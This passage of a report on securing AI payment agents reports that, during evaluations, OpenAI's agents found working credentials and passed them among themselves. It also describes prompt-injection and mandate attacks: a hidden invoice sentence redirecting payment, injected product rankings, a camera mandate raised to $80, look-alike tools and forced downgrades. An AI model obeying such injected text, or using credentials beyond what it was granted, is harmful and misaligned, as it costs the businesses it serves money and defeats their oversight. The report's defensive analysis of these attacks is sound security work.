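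Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with an interpreter that keeps all tool output out of the instruction channel. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the design is a better reason for confidence than the 0.0% result.

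False data can also make an agent follow the wrong branch of its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a screen. The planner has to anticipate what might appear on the screen and write a branch for each possibility. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, so a company should prefer a payment tool with fixed parameters to an agent that clicks through the bank's website.

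*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reduces this risk by fixing the permitted destinations and tools for each branch in advance. Applied to an invoice plan with one branch that pays and another that refers the invoice to staff, this would let only the first branch call the payment tool. The restriction doesn't help if false data leads the plan to the payment branch.

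A plan can leak information without sending it. If the plan sends one of two harmless messages depending on a confidential figure, a recipient who knows the plan learns something about the figure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags miss such leaks if they track only the data and not which branch the plan takes.

### The invoice agent as a reader and a payer

The invoice agent follows almost the same steps for every invoice, so a programmer can write the plan once instead of having a model generate it. The company can then split the agent in two.

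The reader is a quarantined model with no tools. Software starts a new reader for each invoice and accepts only five fields from it: a supplier from the company's list, an order number, an amount, a due date, and a reason for referral chosen from a fixed list. There is no field for an account number or a comment.

The payer agent receives the first four fields and the company's own number for the invoice, but not the invoice itself. It has two tools. The first lists a supplier's open orders, omitting product descriptions, which suppliers may have written. If a supplier quotes the wrong order number, the payer can use this list to look for another order that fits. The second tool requests payment of an invoice against an order. The policy engine checks each request, and the payment software takes the amount from the reader's fields and the account from the supplier records.

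Under the Rule of Two, the reader has only untrustworthy inputs, while the payer has sensitive access and the power to act. This works only if the fields passed to the payer can't carry instructions. If a developer later adds a "notes" field to help the payer with difficult cases, an attacker can use it to reach the payment tool again.

The forged $9,200 invoice, with its hidden sentence about a new bank account, now has a different result:

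| Stage | One agent with four tools | Reader and payer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The hidden sentence enters a context with access to all four tools | The hidden sentence enters the reader's context, with no tools |
| If the model follows it | The agent puts the attacker's account on file | The reader has no field for the account, and software discards any extra text |
| Payment request | The agent asks the bank to pay the attacker's account | The payer names the invoice and the order |
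| Check | The bank accepts the agent's login | The policy engine checks the supplier, order, delivery and amount |
| Result | The attacker receives $9,200 | The real supplier receives $9,200, or the engine refuses because the goods haven't arrived |

The company might pay the supplier early and then have to sort out a duplicate when the real invoice arrives, but the thief gets nothing. The dishonest supplier's $900 freight surcharge fails too, because the reader reports $4,800, the order is for $3,900, and the policy engine blocks the payment. The hidden note about the purchasing department's approval never reaches the payer.

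False data in a permitted field is harder to stop. Suppose a supplier has an open order for $3,900 and sends an ordinary invoice for goods it never shipped. The supplier, order number, amount and date are all valid and match the company's records. Typed fields accept them, and CaMeL's tags would show only that the amount came from an invoice, as they would for an honest one. The policy engine can detect the false invoice only by checking a record that the supplier can't write to, in this case the warehouse's record of deliveries. For services such as consulting, there may be no such record unless an employee confirms that someone did the work.

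An attacker can also falsify the reason for referral. An injection could make the reader report no problem with an invoice that the company is disputing. The reader's answer can therefore refer an invoice to staff, but it shouldn't be able to clear one. The list of disputed invoices has to come from the company's own records.

If the software works as intended, a supplier that puts an injection in an invoice now gains little more than it would from an ordinary lie. The most a supplier could take in a month is the value of its own open orders, or $80,000 for the largest, instead of the whole $1.2 million. The redesign doesn't protect against an intruder who changes the payment software or the policy engine's rules, because that attack bypasses both models.

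This protection takes staff time. The old agent could read an explanation of a genuine surcharge or a part delivery and act on it, but the payer never sees the explanation. If 60 of the 600 monthly invoices now go to a person, at ten minutes each, they take ten hours a month. Those employees will read the original documents, including any false explanations, so they need a way to check the claims without relying on the invoice.

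## Giving the agent an identity and proving what it may pay

The payer half of the redesigned invoice agent can only request payment of a particular invoice against a particular order. The payment software must still verify which program made the request, on whose behalf, and that the permission covers this payment. A username and password that the agent shares with a person can't prove these things.

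### The trouble with borrowed logins

The quickest way to connect an agent to a finance system is to give it an employee's login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, warns that people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, which makes it hard to tell who did what. NIST considers this a particular problem for financial transactions, which need non-repudiation, meaning proof of who acted that the person can't plausibly deny later.

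Suppose the company's agent uses the login of a clerk who also helps with payroll. If a payment turns out to be fraudulent, the company can't tell from the log whether the clerk or the agent sent it. The agent can also open the payroll system, which it doesn't need. And if the company suspects the agent has been hijacked, it can't shut out the agent without shutting out the clerk. NIST sees similar problems when employees run an agent on their own computers under their own accounts.

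An agent that the company set up properly can also acquire a password later. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. NIST notes that an agent could use this feature to request a password and then impersonate the user. The MCP specification warns against using the feature to request sensitive information, but staff also need to know that it shouldn't be used this way.

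Many companies give software an API key instead, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with every request. The key doesn't prove who is using it, because anyone with a copy can send the same string. NIST adds that such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent looking for another way to finish its task may find them. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes how, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and passed the access information to one another. The evaluator METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part in the resulting attack.

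### An identity of the agent's own

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying them to the person or system that operates it. The company would register the reader and the payer separately. The reader's credentials would give access only to the invoice mailbox, so anyone who stole them could not use them to make a payment.

SPIFFE, one of the standards NIST mentions, can supply these identities. A trusted service inspects where and how a program is running. If the details match an entry the company has registered, the service issues a short-lived identity document. The program therefore doesn't need a stored password, which could leak.

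Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. A credential that expires after five minutes is useless to someone who finds it in yesterday's log. Another standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), ties a credential to a secret key. The program must sign each request with that key, so the credential doesn't work on its own. Like a password, the key belongs in the software around the model and never in the model's context.

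Both measures protect against someone else pretending to be the agent, but they don't stop a hijacked agent, which would make its requests through the proper software with the proper key.

The company also has to keep its list of identities up to date. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, set out to extend its risk framework to agents and concluded that agents needed a separate one. Biometric Update reports that Kantara's concerns include identities that still exist after their agents are gone and "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its permissions stay the same. Giving the payer a new tool without reviewing its old approvals would cause drift.

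### Permission to pay one invoice

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access without giving it a password. An authorisation server issues a token, which the program shows to the service it is trying to use. Traditional tokens describe permissions with short labels called scopes. A scope such as "payments" is far too broad because it would let the payer pay any invoice.

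Two extensions to OAuth help. Token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another that records who is acting for whom. Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023, replace the short label with a structured description of the permitted action. Here is how the company could combine them for the $9,200 invoice:

1. The accounts manager signs in and starts the day's payment run. The authorisation server issues a token that represents her and is good only for this run.
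2. The payer asks to pay invoice 417 against order 2291. The software around it sends the authorisation server the manager's token, the payer's own token and a description of the payment.
3. The server confirms that the manager may delegate this work to the payer. It also asks the policy engine whether the supplier, order, delivery and amount are in order.
4. If everything passes, the server issues a new token that lasts five minutes and works only with the payment software.
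5. The payment software checks the token, marks the invoice as paid and sends the money to the account on file.

In simplified form, the new token contains:

```
subject:   accounts-manager
actor:     payer-agent
audience:  payment-software
expires:   09:05
permission:
  type:    supplier_payment
  action:  pay
  invoice: 417
  order:   2291
  amount:  9200.00 USD
```

The "actor" line is essential because token exchange also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the manager. The payment software then could not tell the manager from the agent, which is the same problem a shared login creates.

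If the payment software exchanges the token again to call another service, the next token can name the payment software as the current actor and list the payer as an earlier one. Investigators can follow this chain, but the standard allows services to consider only the subject and the current actor when deciding whether to grant access. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, that aims to carry the details along the whole chain so that permissions narrow at each step.

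As with the narrower payment tool, ordinary software should fill in the details from the company's records. Otherwise the server could issue a valid token for the wrong sum. The payment software also has to mark the invoice as paid, since an ordinary OAuth token works repeatedly until it expires.

The token proves that the manager delegated the payment run to the payer, but proving that she looked at invoice 417 would require a separate record of her approval.

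### NIST's ten tenets

NIST's work on agent identity began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In it, NCCoE asked how AI agents differ from other software agents and how existing identity standards might need to change. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said the paper drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, he said respondents were divided over whether standards should evolve or change more radically, with more favouring evolution.

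On 27 October 2026 NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets together say that every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. What an agent may do should be separate from what it decides to try. A record that the agent can't alter should show what it did.

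NIST expects organisations to combine the tenets. Preventing a confused deputy attack, for example, takes delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. In the token for invoice 417, the chain of delegation alone would show that the manager had authorised the payer, but a payer with a general payment permission could still send $9,200 to the wrong supplier. Limiting the token to one invoice prevents that only if software outside the model decides which invoice qualifies.

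NIST says current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. It plans to test implementations with commercial products and publish a detailed practice guide. In the meantime, NCCoE is accepting comments on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The OpenID Foundation sees a similar gap between the fine-grained control people expect from access systems and what organisations have put in place. Consumer agents are harder to manage than a company's own, NIST says, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to distinguish it from the customer. Work on credentials that tie such an agent to its user is still early.

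Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells identity verification, raises a problem that even a system meeting all ten tenets would face. An agent can show that it authenticated with a valid passkey (a cryptographic replacement for a password) even though nobody has verified what it is trying to do. Payment mandates are an attempt to also record what the agent is trying to do.

### How payment mandates work

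A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the record hasn't changed since it was signed. Google published the first version of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away and defences against replay, the reuse of an old authorisation.

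As Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Mandate*, AP2 has five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart, drafts the mandates and carries out the payment.
- The merchant signs the final checkout and later verifies that the user authorised it.
- The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment credential for limited use.
- The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential fits the checkout, then settles the payment.
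- The trusted surface, such as a secure screen in an app, shows the user what the mandate contains and obtains consent.

The protocol uses two kinds of mandate, each with an open and a closed form:

| Mandate | Who checks it | Open form | Closed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | The user's goals and restrictions, before there is a cart | Authorises one final checkout |
| Payment | Credential provider, payment processor and any card network | Restrictions on the payment | Authorises a specific amount |

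Both closed mandates contain the same hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the checkout that the merchant signed. Changing one digit of the price would change the fingerprint, and verification fails if someone tries to use the payment mandate for a different cart.

AP2 is built around an online checkout, which a supplier's emailed invoice doesn't have. But suppose the company also uses a shopping agent to buy printer paper. An office manager asks for 20 cartons, and the agent finds them for $27 each, or $540 in total.

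**With the user present**, the merchant signs the $540 checkout and the agent drafts the two closed mandates. The trusted surface displays them to the office manager, who approves them. Depending on the setup, the signature comes from her own credential or from a key held by a trusted agent provider. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the checkout it signed, the processor takes the payment, and both sides issue receipts.

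**With the user absent**, the office manager approves open mandates before she leaves. They might allow 20 cartons of paper from either of two named sellers for at most $600. They also contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds the paper, it writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider then check that the purchase falls within the open mandates. The office manager doesn't see the final cart before the company pays for it.

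### Card networks and checkout schemes

Visa, Mastercard, OpenAI and Stripe have launched schemes that overlap with AP2. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens that stand in for a card number. Visa Intelligent Commerce, announced the same month, also uses such tokens. In October 2025, Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses signed messages to help merchants distinguish approved agents from unknown bots. OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 to standardise the checkout between an agent and a merchant. With it, Stripe introduced a payment token restricted to one seller and a maximum amount.

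These were the designs at launch, so a company should check the current terms before choosing one. Recognising an approved agent helps a merchant turn away impostors, while a restricted token limits the damage if someone steals it. AP2's open mandates go further in recording what the user wanted the agent to buy. Because these features protect different things, none makes the others unnecessary. Aviv and colleagues cite a comparison by Hu and Rong, who found no protocol that fully ensures both the integrity of an authorisation and accountability for settling the payment.

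### Attacks on AP2's first version

A signature protects a mandate only after it is signed. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested what an attacker could do before then. They built a shopping system following AP2 v0.1, with the user present and four agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran ten trials without an attack and ten with each of two attacks, all beginning with a request for outdoor basketball shoes.

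In the first attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first. The agent did so in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. In six of the trials with the attack, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so it was harder to tell the instruction's effect from an honest recommendation.

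In the second attack, a malicious user tried to get the agent to reveal other customers' information. The attack succeeded in two of ten trials, and the system partially attempted the access in three more. In one failure, the system accepted the identity the user typed in and retrieved that person's data without checking again.

Ten trials leave a lot of uncertainty. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as low as 69% for the first attack and anywhere from about 3% to 56% for the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model, and newer ones resist injections much better. The first test measured rankings, not completed purchases. A user who read the cart could still refuse the shoes, though she might not know that the agent had ranked a better pair lower.

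Debi and colleagues propose filtering outside content for injections and checking sensitive tool calls with software that the model can't influence. The second measure is well suited to the data leak, because software can compare the logged-in customer with the customer whose record the agent requests, and refuse if they differ. It helps much less with the shoes, because no company database lists the best pair for this user.

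### Forty-eight threats to version 0.2

Aviv and colleagues examined the newer version of AP2 in August 2026. They divided a transaction into five phases, from setting up keys to storing receipts, and considered five ways of deploying the protocol. The simplest has one agent for the shopper and one for the merchant. The others add separate tool servers, teams of agents, a marketplace between the shopper and many sellers, or a tool server that both sides share. For each threat, they recorded who could carry it out, what access the attacker needed and which deployments it affected.

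They found 48 threats and scored each for severity. To get the score, they averaged a standard vulnerability rating with a rating for agent features such as autonomy and unpredictability, then multiplied the result by 0.97 because the attacks exist only as demonstrations. For example, poisoning the agent's context before signing was rated 8.3 and 6.5, for a final score of 7.2. Eight threats scored at least 7.0, the threshold for "high", in at least one deployment.

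Five demonstrations covered all eight. The most instructive involves a user who wants one camera for no more than $50 and plans to be away during the purchase:

1. The shopping agent includes a smaller agent that compares each draft mandate with the user's request. A software update changes its instructions so that it accepts deviations the context seems to justify.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
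3. The merchant's quote tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent copies this into the open payment mandate, which now has an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money.
4. The smaller agent raises no warning. The trusted surface describes the ceiling and the missing payee as room for checkout costs, and the user approves.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera. The agent signs, and every check passes.

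Aviv and colleagues suggest a fix for each weakness. The company should treat a change to an agent's instructions as a software release, with a version number and a record of who made it. A fixed rule outside the model should determine when to alert the user. Merchant text may supply a price but should never be able to raise the spending ceiling. The trusted surface should display the exact maximum, flag a missing payee restriction, and reject a change to either unless the user has explicitly authorised it.

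In the other four demonstrations, the attacker exploits the systems around the mandate:

| Attack | What happens | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike tool | A competitor registers a tool under a similar name, collects transaction details from misdirected requests and uses them to call the credential provider | Tie each tool name to one server, and require callers to sign their identity and role |
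| Mixed-up customers | A merchant on a shared platform uses its own access to retrieve payment tokens belonging to a rival's customers | Label every stored token with its merchant and check the label at each request |
| Forced downgrade | A false address that differs by one character leads the agent to a service using v0.1, without the newer defences | Require an exact match and stop if there isn't one |
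| False risk data | A thief with a stolen card runs a shopping agent that reports a low risk score and a security check that never happened | Accept risk data only when an authorised source has signed it |

These are conventional security problems with well-understood fixes, and most would exist even if the language models reasoned perfectly. A company that tested its agent only for prompt injection would miss them.

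One person assigned the original severity ratings. Eight others then rated a sample of 25 threats between them and reached the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This shows that people can apply the scoring system consistently, but it doesn't measure how often the attacks would happen. The team ran its attacks on a system it had built itself because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. It also didn't test whether a bank or card network would have caught the resulting payments.

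The team's security scanner found 14 of the 18 threats in its test deployments. One of the four it missed was poisoned context in the version with teams of agents, so a clean scan wouldn't rule out the camera attack.

### Why a valid mandate can be wrong

Someone checking a mandate can tell which key signed it, whether anyone has altered it, whether it matches the merchant's checkout and whether the purchase is within the user's restrictions. The camera purchase passes all of these checks, because its $80 price is within the mandate's $80 ceiling. The user's real limit was $50, but it appeared only in her conversation with the agent. The agent drafted the mandate after reading the merchant's claims, and the verifiers could check the purchase only against that mandate.

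This can happen without an attacker. In another of the 48 threats, the user leaves out a restriction and the agent fills the gap itself when it should have asked. The display may also summarise the mandate in words that differ from the fields the user is signing. In each case the signature is valid, which may make it harder for the user to argue later that she never wanted the purchase.

The company can reduce the problem by taking the restrictions from a source that neither the agent nor the seller can change. For the printer paper, the purchasing system could write the two sellers and the $600 ceiling into the open mandates. A seller's claim that the paper needs $700 of authorisation would have no effect. A hidden instruction might still lead the agent to choose cartons at $30 when the same paper is available for $27. The total would be exactly $600, so the mandate would be valid, but the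 company would have wasted $60.

Supplier invoices are easier to protect in this respect because the company's staff choose the supplier and agree the price before the invoice arrives, and the purchase order records both. The token for invoice 417 can therefore be based on a decision staff have already made, whereas a shopping agent makes part of the purchasing decision itself.

Aviv and colleagues want agent payment protocols to bind the relevant context to the mandate, including the tool results and choices that led to the cart, or to refuse the purchase when they can't. For the camera purchase, this record would show that the $80 ceiling came from the merchant, and a fixed rule could reject it for that reason. The record would help less with the paper purchase, where the seller's prices are real and the agent chose poorly between them.

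## Setting spending limits and enforcing them outside the model

The token for invoice 417 allows one payment, but it doesn't limit how many such tokens the payer can obtain in a day. *AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents, writes a budget into each token, but that budget is only a ceiling for the token and doesn't keep a running balance. Other software has to add up the spending and stop it at a limit.

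Spending limits work even when nobody recognises the attack, so they reduce all six of the $1.2 million threats in the threat table.

### Kinds of limit

Suppose the company requires a person to approve any invoice of $5,000 or more. The agent pays the 540 smaller invoices without approval, an average of 27 invoices and $32,400 a day. The company sets a daily cap of $45,000, which is 39% above that average to allow for busy days. It also adds other kinds of limits, because each kind stops a different loss.

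| Limit | Setting for unapproved payments | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per payment | Under $5,000 | One huge payment, such as one caused by a lost decimal point | Many payments of $4,900 |
| Per period | $45,000 in any 24 hours and $700,000 a month | Emptying the account in a burst | Theft that stays under the cap |
| Per payee | Each supplier's usual monthly total plus a margin; $2,000 a day for all new payees together | One payee taking the whole allowance | Small overcharges by many suppliers |
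| Payee allowlist | Accounts in the supplier records, which only employees can change | Payments to strangers | A dishonest supplier |
| Minimum balance | $60,000 stays in the account | Draining money that approved payments need | Theft of anything above the minimum |
| Expiry | Permission ends with the day's payment run | Use of a forgotten permission | Misuse during the run |
| Total budget | Invoices against an order can't exceed the order | Billing one order repeatedly | Invoices for goods that never arrived |

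The company can also keep less money in the account. Depositing about $60,000 each working day, instead of a month's money at once, would make the loss far smaller if every other limit failed.

### Why a limit in the prompt is only a request

If the company wrote "never pay more than $45,000 a day" in the agent's standing instructions, the model would usually comply, but the limit is only text in its context, and a hijacked model may ignore it. The model may also be unable to track its total spending. If the software starts a new context for each invoice, that context doesn't show what the agent paid an hour ago. Two copies of the agent working in parallel can't see each other's payments either.

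Models can exceed a stated limit even when no one is attacking them. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites research in which models often generated more text than the prompt allowed when the limit was tight.

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, directly compared instructions with enforcement. People in a public contest had written 4,371 attacks on an agent at a simulated bank, and Uchibeke replayed them against 14 models. In one condition, any transfer the model requested went ahead, while in the other, ordinary software first checked the transfer against the rules on payees and amounts. At the three difficulty levels that allowed some payees and forbade others, money went to a forbidden payee in 140 of 76,842 trials without the check and in none of the 69,297 trials with it.

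The attacker caused 112 of the 140 failures by sending messages that contained a fake tool result showing that the payee had passed verification. The fake result had no effect on the outside check, which looked up the payee independently.

Uchibeke's company develops the specification behind the check. Many of the trials also came from the same contest sessions, and if each session is counted only once, zero failures is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.38%. The check also allowed payments in 25,370 trials, all to permitted payees. Every trial began with an attack, so some of those payments may not have been legitimate, since an allowlist controls who receives money but doesn't check whether the company owes it.

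### A policy check, step by step

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a policy engine for agents that pay from cryptocurrency wallets. It runs eight checks in a fixed order. Here is how they would apply if the payer asked to send a supplier $1,200 at 10 a.m.:

1. Is the amount within the limit for one payment? The limit is $5,000, so it passes.
2. Is the time within the permitted hours? The company allows payments from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on working days.
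3. Is the recipient's address on the allowlist? For the company, this means the supplier's bank account.
4. Is the payment going over a permitted blockchain? The company's equivalent is a rule that allows only domestic bank transfers.
5. Is the type of action permitted? The agent may send a single payment but may not set up a recurring one.
6. If the policy requires a person to review the first payment, has the agent already made a successful payment under this policy?
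7. Will enough money remain in the account afterwards?
8. Does the payment fit within the daily, weekly and monthly budgets, counting money already reserved for other payments?

If every check passes, the engine approves the payment. If any check fails, it sends the request to a person, who has 30 minutes by default to approve it before it expires. The budget check comes last, which makes sense because the engine reserves the money during that check and would otherwise have to release it whenever a later check failed.

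AESP's protection depends on how the company installs it. The agent must be able to reach the payment function only through the engine. The engine must keep its limits and running totals where the agent can't write to them, so that the agent can't raise its own cap. The engine must also read the amount and recipient from the payment itself, because a hijacked agent could describe a $4,900 payment as $49. *TrustBound* (2026) applies the same rule to online purchases. Its software rejects a signed checkout for $200 if a separate note gives the price as $1.

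Wang has published the code with 208 software tests but has not yet reported how well the checks stop attacks. In the planned evaluation, the goal is to automatically block at least 90% of 1,000 unauthorised requests while stopping or referring at most 5% of 500 legitimate ones. Until those results appear, AESP is more useful to the company as a checklist than as evidence that the checks work.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. For the company, that means also asking its bank for a daily limit on the account. This limit might be $100,000 to leave room for approved payments, but it would still apply if an intruder took over the company's payment software.

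### Reserving money before paying

A budget check can fail when two requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has paid $44,000 in the past 24 hours, which leaves $1,000, and two copies of the payer each request a $900 payment. If the software reads the total for both requests before it records either payment, it approves both, and the total reaches $45,800, which is $800 over budget.

AESP prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the amount in one step, with no other request in between. The first request reserves $900, which leaves only $100, so the second goes to a person. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this with parallel agents sharing a budget for model calls. The agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, but never with one that handled one request at a time.

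Releasing a reservation is harder, because the software may not know whether a payment went through. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with two agents, A and B, and an allowance of one payment each:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controlling software stops waiting and returns A's allowance to the shared budget.
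4. B uses the returned allowance for a second payment.
5. A's original payment goes through after all, so the agents have made three payments with an allowance of two.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the money reserved for as long as the outcome is uncertain. Leaving aside allowances in transit between agents, their accounting rule is:

available + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = total issued

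Money stays in the "uncertain" category after a timeout, and leaves it only when the software has reliable proof that the payment succeeded or failed, or when the company writes off that part of the allowance. Similarly, in *TrustBound*, if an agent has claimed $300 of a $500 travel budget, the $300 stays reserved even after someone cancels the agent's allowance, because the agent may already have spent it.

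For the invoice agent, an unanswered request to the bank should keep counting towards the $45,000, although several such requests could hold up genuine invoices until someone checks with the bank. The payment software should also reuse the original reference when it retries a request, so that a bank that supports this can recognise the retry and not pay twice.

### How limits fail

**Many small payments.** If the company limited only the size of each payment, a hijacked agent could empty the $1.2 million account in 245 payments of up to $4,900. The daily cap allows only nine such payments in 24 hours. But a patient thief could take just the part of the daily cap that genuine invoices leave unused, which averages $12,600 a day, or $252,000 a month. The company therefore also needs the $700,000 monthly limit, which is only $52,000 above the usual monthly total for genuine invoices.

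Under a limit that resets at midnight, an agent can spend $45,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $45,000 two minutes later. A rolling window prevents this by always counting the previous 24 hours of spending. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, the documentation for a service that lets businesses issue payment cards, gives midnight UTC as the start of every date-based window, which is early evening in New York. Circle, which provides wallets for AI agents, uses rolling windows. AESP uses them for its daily and weekly limits but a calendar month for its monthly limit.

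The rolling window can delay some payments slightly. If Monday's last payment went out at 9:20 a.m., it still counts toward the limit at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, so some of Tuesday's invoices may have to wait 20 minutes.

A provider's limit may also be inexact. Stripe warns that its running totals can lag by up to 30 seconds, long enough for an agent to make many purchases, and that tips and fees added later can push spending over a limit. A company that needs an exact cap should keep its own ledger and reserve money in it before each purchase.

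**Overlapping policies.** AESP approves a payment if any of the agent's policies allows it. This lets a company give each supplier a separate policy, but it also means that a strict policy can't block a payment that a looser one allows. If someone wrote an emergency policy after a flood, allowing payments of up to $50,000 to any builder, and forgot to remove it, a $40,000 payment to a builder could pass even if it failed the everyday policy. Stripe and Circle apply the strictest limit when several overlap, which is safer when people forget old rules. A company using AESP's approach should put an expiry date on every exception and keep one overall cap that no exception can raise.

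A limit on new payees fails if the software identifies payees by name. If a thief persuades an employee to change the account number for a supplier the company already pays, the software will not apply the limit. It should therefore treat every new account number as a new payee. AESP's sixth check has a bigger gap, because it tests only whether the agent has made a payment under the policy before. After one reviewed payment to anybody, the check passes for every recipient, leaving the allowlist to block unknown recipients.

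The company also has to decide when a payee stops being new. If one successful payment were enough, a thief posing as a supplier could send an invoice for $20 and follow it with larger ones. Treating the payee as new for 30 days after the first payment gives the real supplier time to complain that its money hasn't arrived.

**Several agents on one account.** Three agents that each have a $45,000 daily cap can together spend $135,000 a day. AESP deducts a subordinate agent's spending from both its own budget and its parent's, and Ye and Tan require the budgets an agent hands out to total no more than its own. When agents can't reach a shared ledger, Zhu and Wang show that the only safe way to keep them all working is to divide the money in advance. Three agents sharing a $45,000 daily limit would then get $15,000 each, and none could use money that another left unspent.

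Dividing a budget can introduce errors. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, once accepted negative amounts, so a parent agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative one. The developers fixed this in the next version. The invoice agent could have a similar problem with credit notes, which suppliers send to cancel part of a bill. If the software subtracted a false credit note for $40,000 from the day's spending, the agent could pay an extra $40,000. Credit notes should reduce what the company owes the supplier, but not the spending counted toward the cap.

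**Payments the company can't reverse.** AESP lets the owner freeze an agent at any time, but a freeze doesn't recall payments already sent. A new limit may not cancel old permissions either. Circle notes that its policies don't revoke existing allowances, which let another party take money from the wallet without going through Circle's checks. Similarly, a business that tightens its transfer limits should check which direct debits it has authorised.

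Most invoices aren't due for weeks, so the company could hold each approved payment overnight before sending it to the bank. Someone who noticed a problem in the morning could then cancel the payment instead of trying to recover it.

### What the agent itself costs to run

Even an agent with no payment tool spends money, because its owner pays for every call to the model. Ye and Tan describe a research system whose developers set no budget. For eleven days, two of its four agents kept asking each other for clarification, and the bill came to $47,000. A cap of $100 a day would have limited the cost to about $1,100.

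Khan searched public bug reports for 21 agent projects and found 63 confirmed incidents of this kind from 2023 to 2026. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. In another incident, a user of Anthropic's coding agent spent $235 in four days. Khan looked for projects with this problem, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

With 47 related reports, such as requests for a missing budget feature, the catalogue has 110 entries. Khan sorted them by cause:

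| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats a failing step | 27 |
| Costs are missing or wrong in the records | 22 |
| Context keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Several agents overspend a shared budget | 11 |
| Software silently ignores a setting | 6 |
| Images or other media inflate the cost | 6 |

A second person who sorted the entries agreed only moderately with Khan, so the exact counts matter less than the range of causes. One image, for example, produced 31 times as much text as the model's context could hold. A supplier could accidentally cause something similar with a badly scanned invoice.

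Many agent frameworks limit the number of steps, which controls spending poorly because one step can be very expensive. In Khan's tests, step limits let spending reach up to 1,395% of the intended cap. Tools that tracked dollars did better, but they checked the total only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. Khan's software reserves an estimated maximum before each call and refuses the call if that amount would exceed the remaining budget. It never exceeded the cap.

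The estimates have to be generous, which wastes some of the budget. By default, Khan's software reserved four to six times what calls actually cost. A more precise method came close to the true cost but added one to two seconds per call. Neither method works reliably for reasoning models, because providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't cover. For those models, Khan recommends using the provider's own controls first.

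Suppose the invoice agent costs 10 cents per invoice to run, or about $3 a day. A separate cap of $10 a day would leave plenty of room for normal use and stop a loop before it cost much. These running costs should not count toward the $45,000 payment cap, because a $2,000 loop would use only about 4% of it.

### Payments between machines

Some agents pay for data or computing one request at a time. The x402 protocol handles such purchases using HTTP's "Payment Required" status code, 402. When the agent's software requests something, the server replies with a price and a payment address. The software then signs a payment in a digital currency and sends the request again. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) cites an estimate that x402 was handling payments at a rate of $600 million a year in early 2026.

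In these purchases the seller's server sets the price, so a hostile or faulty server can overcharge the agent. It can also redirect the agent in a loop and charge for every request. Suppose the invoice agent buys exchange rates at one cent each. At 50 requests a second, a loop would cost it $1,800 an hour, though no single payment would exceed one cent. The agent needs perhaps 30 rates a day, so a daily cap of $1 would stop the loop in two seconds.

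Stantchev's software sits between the agent and the x402 network and does four things before it lets a payment through:

1. It removes personal information, such as names and email addresses, from the payment's description.
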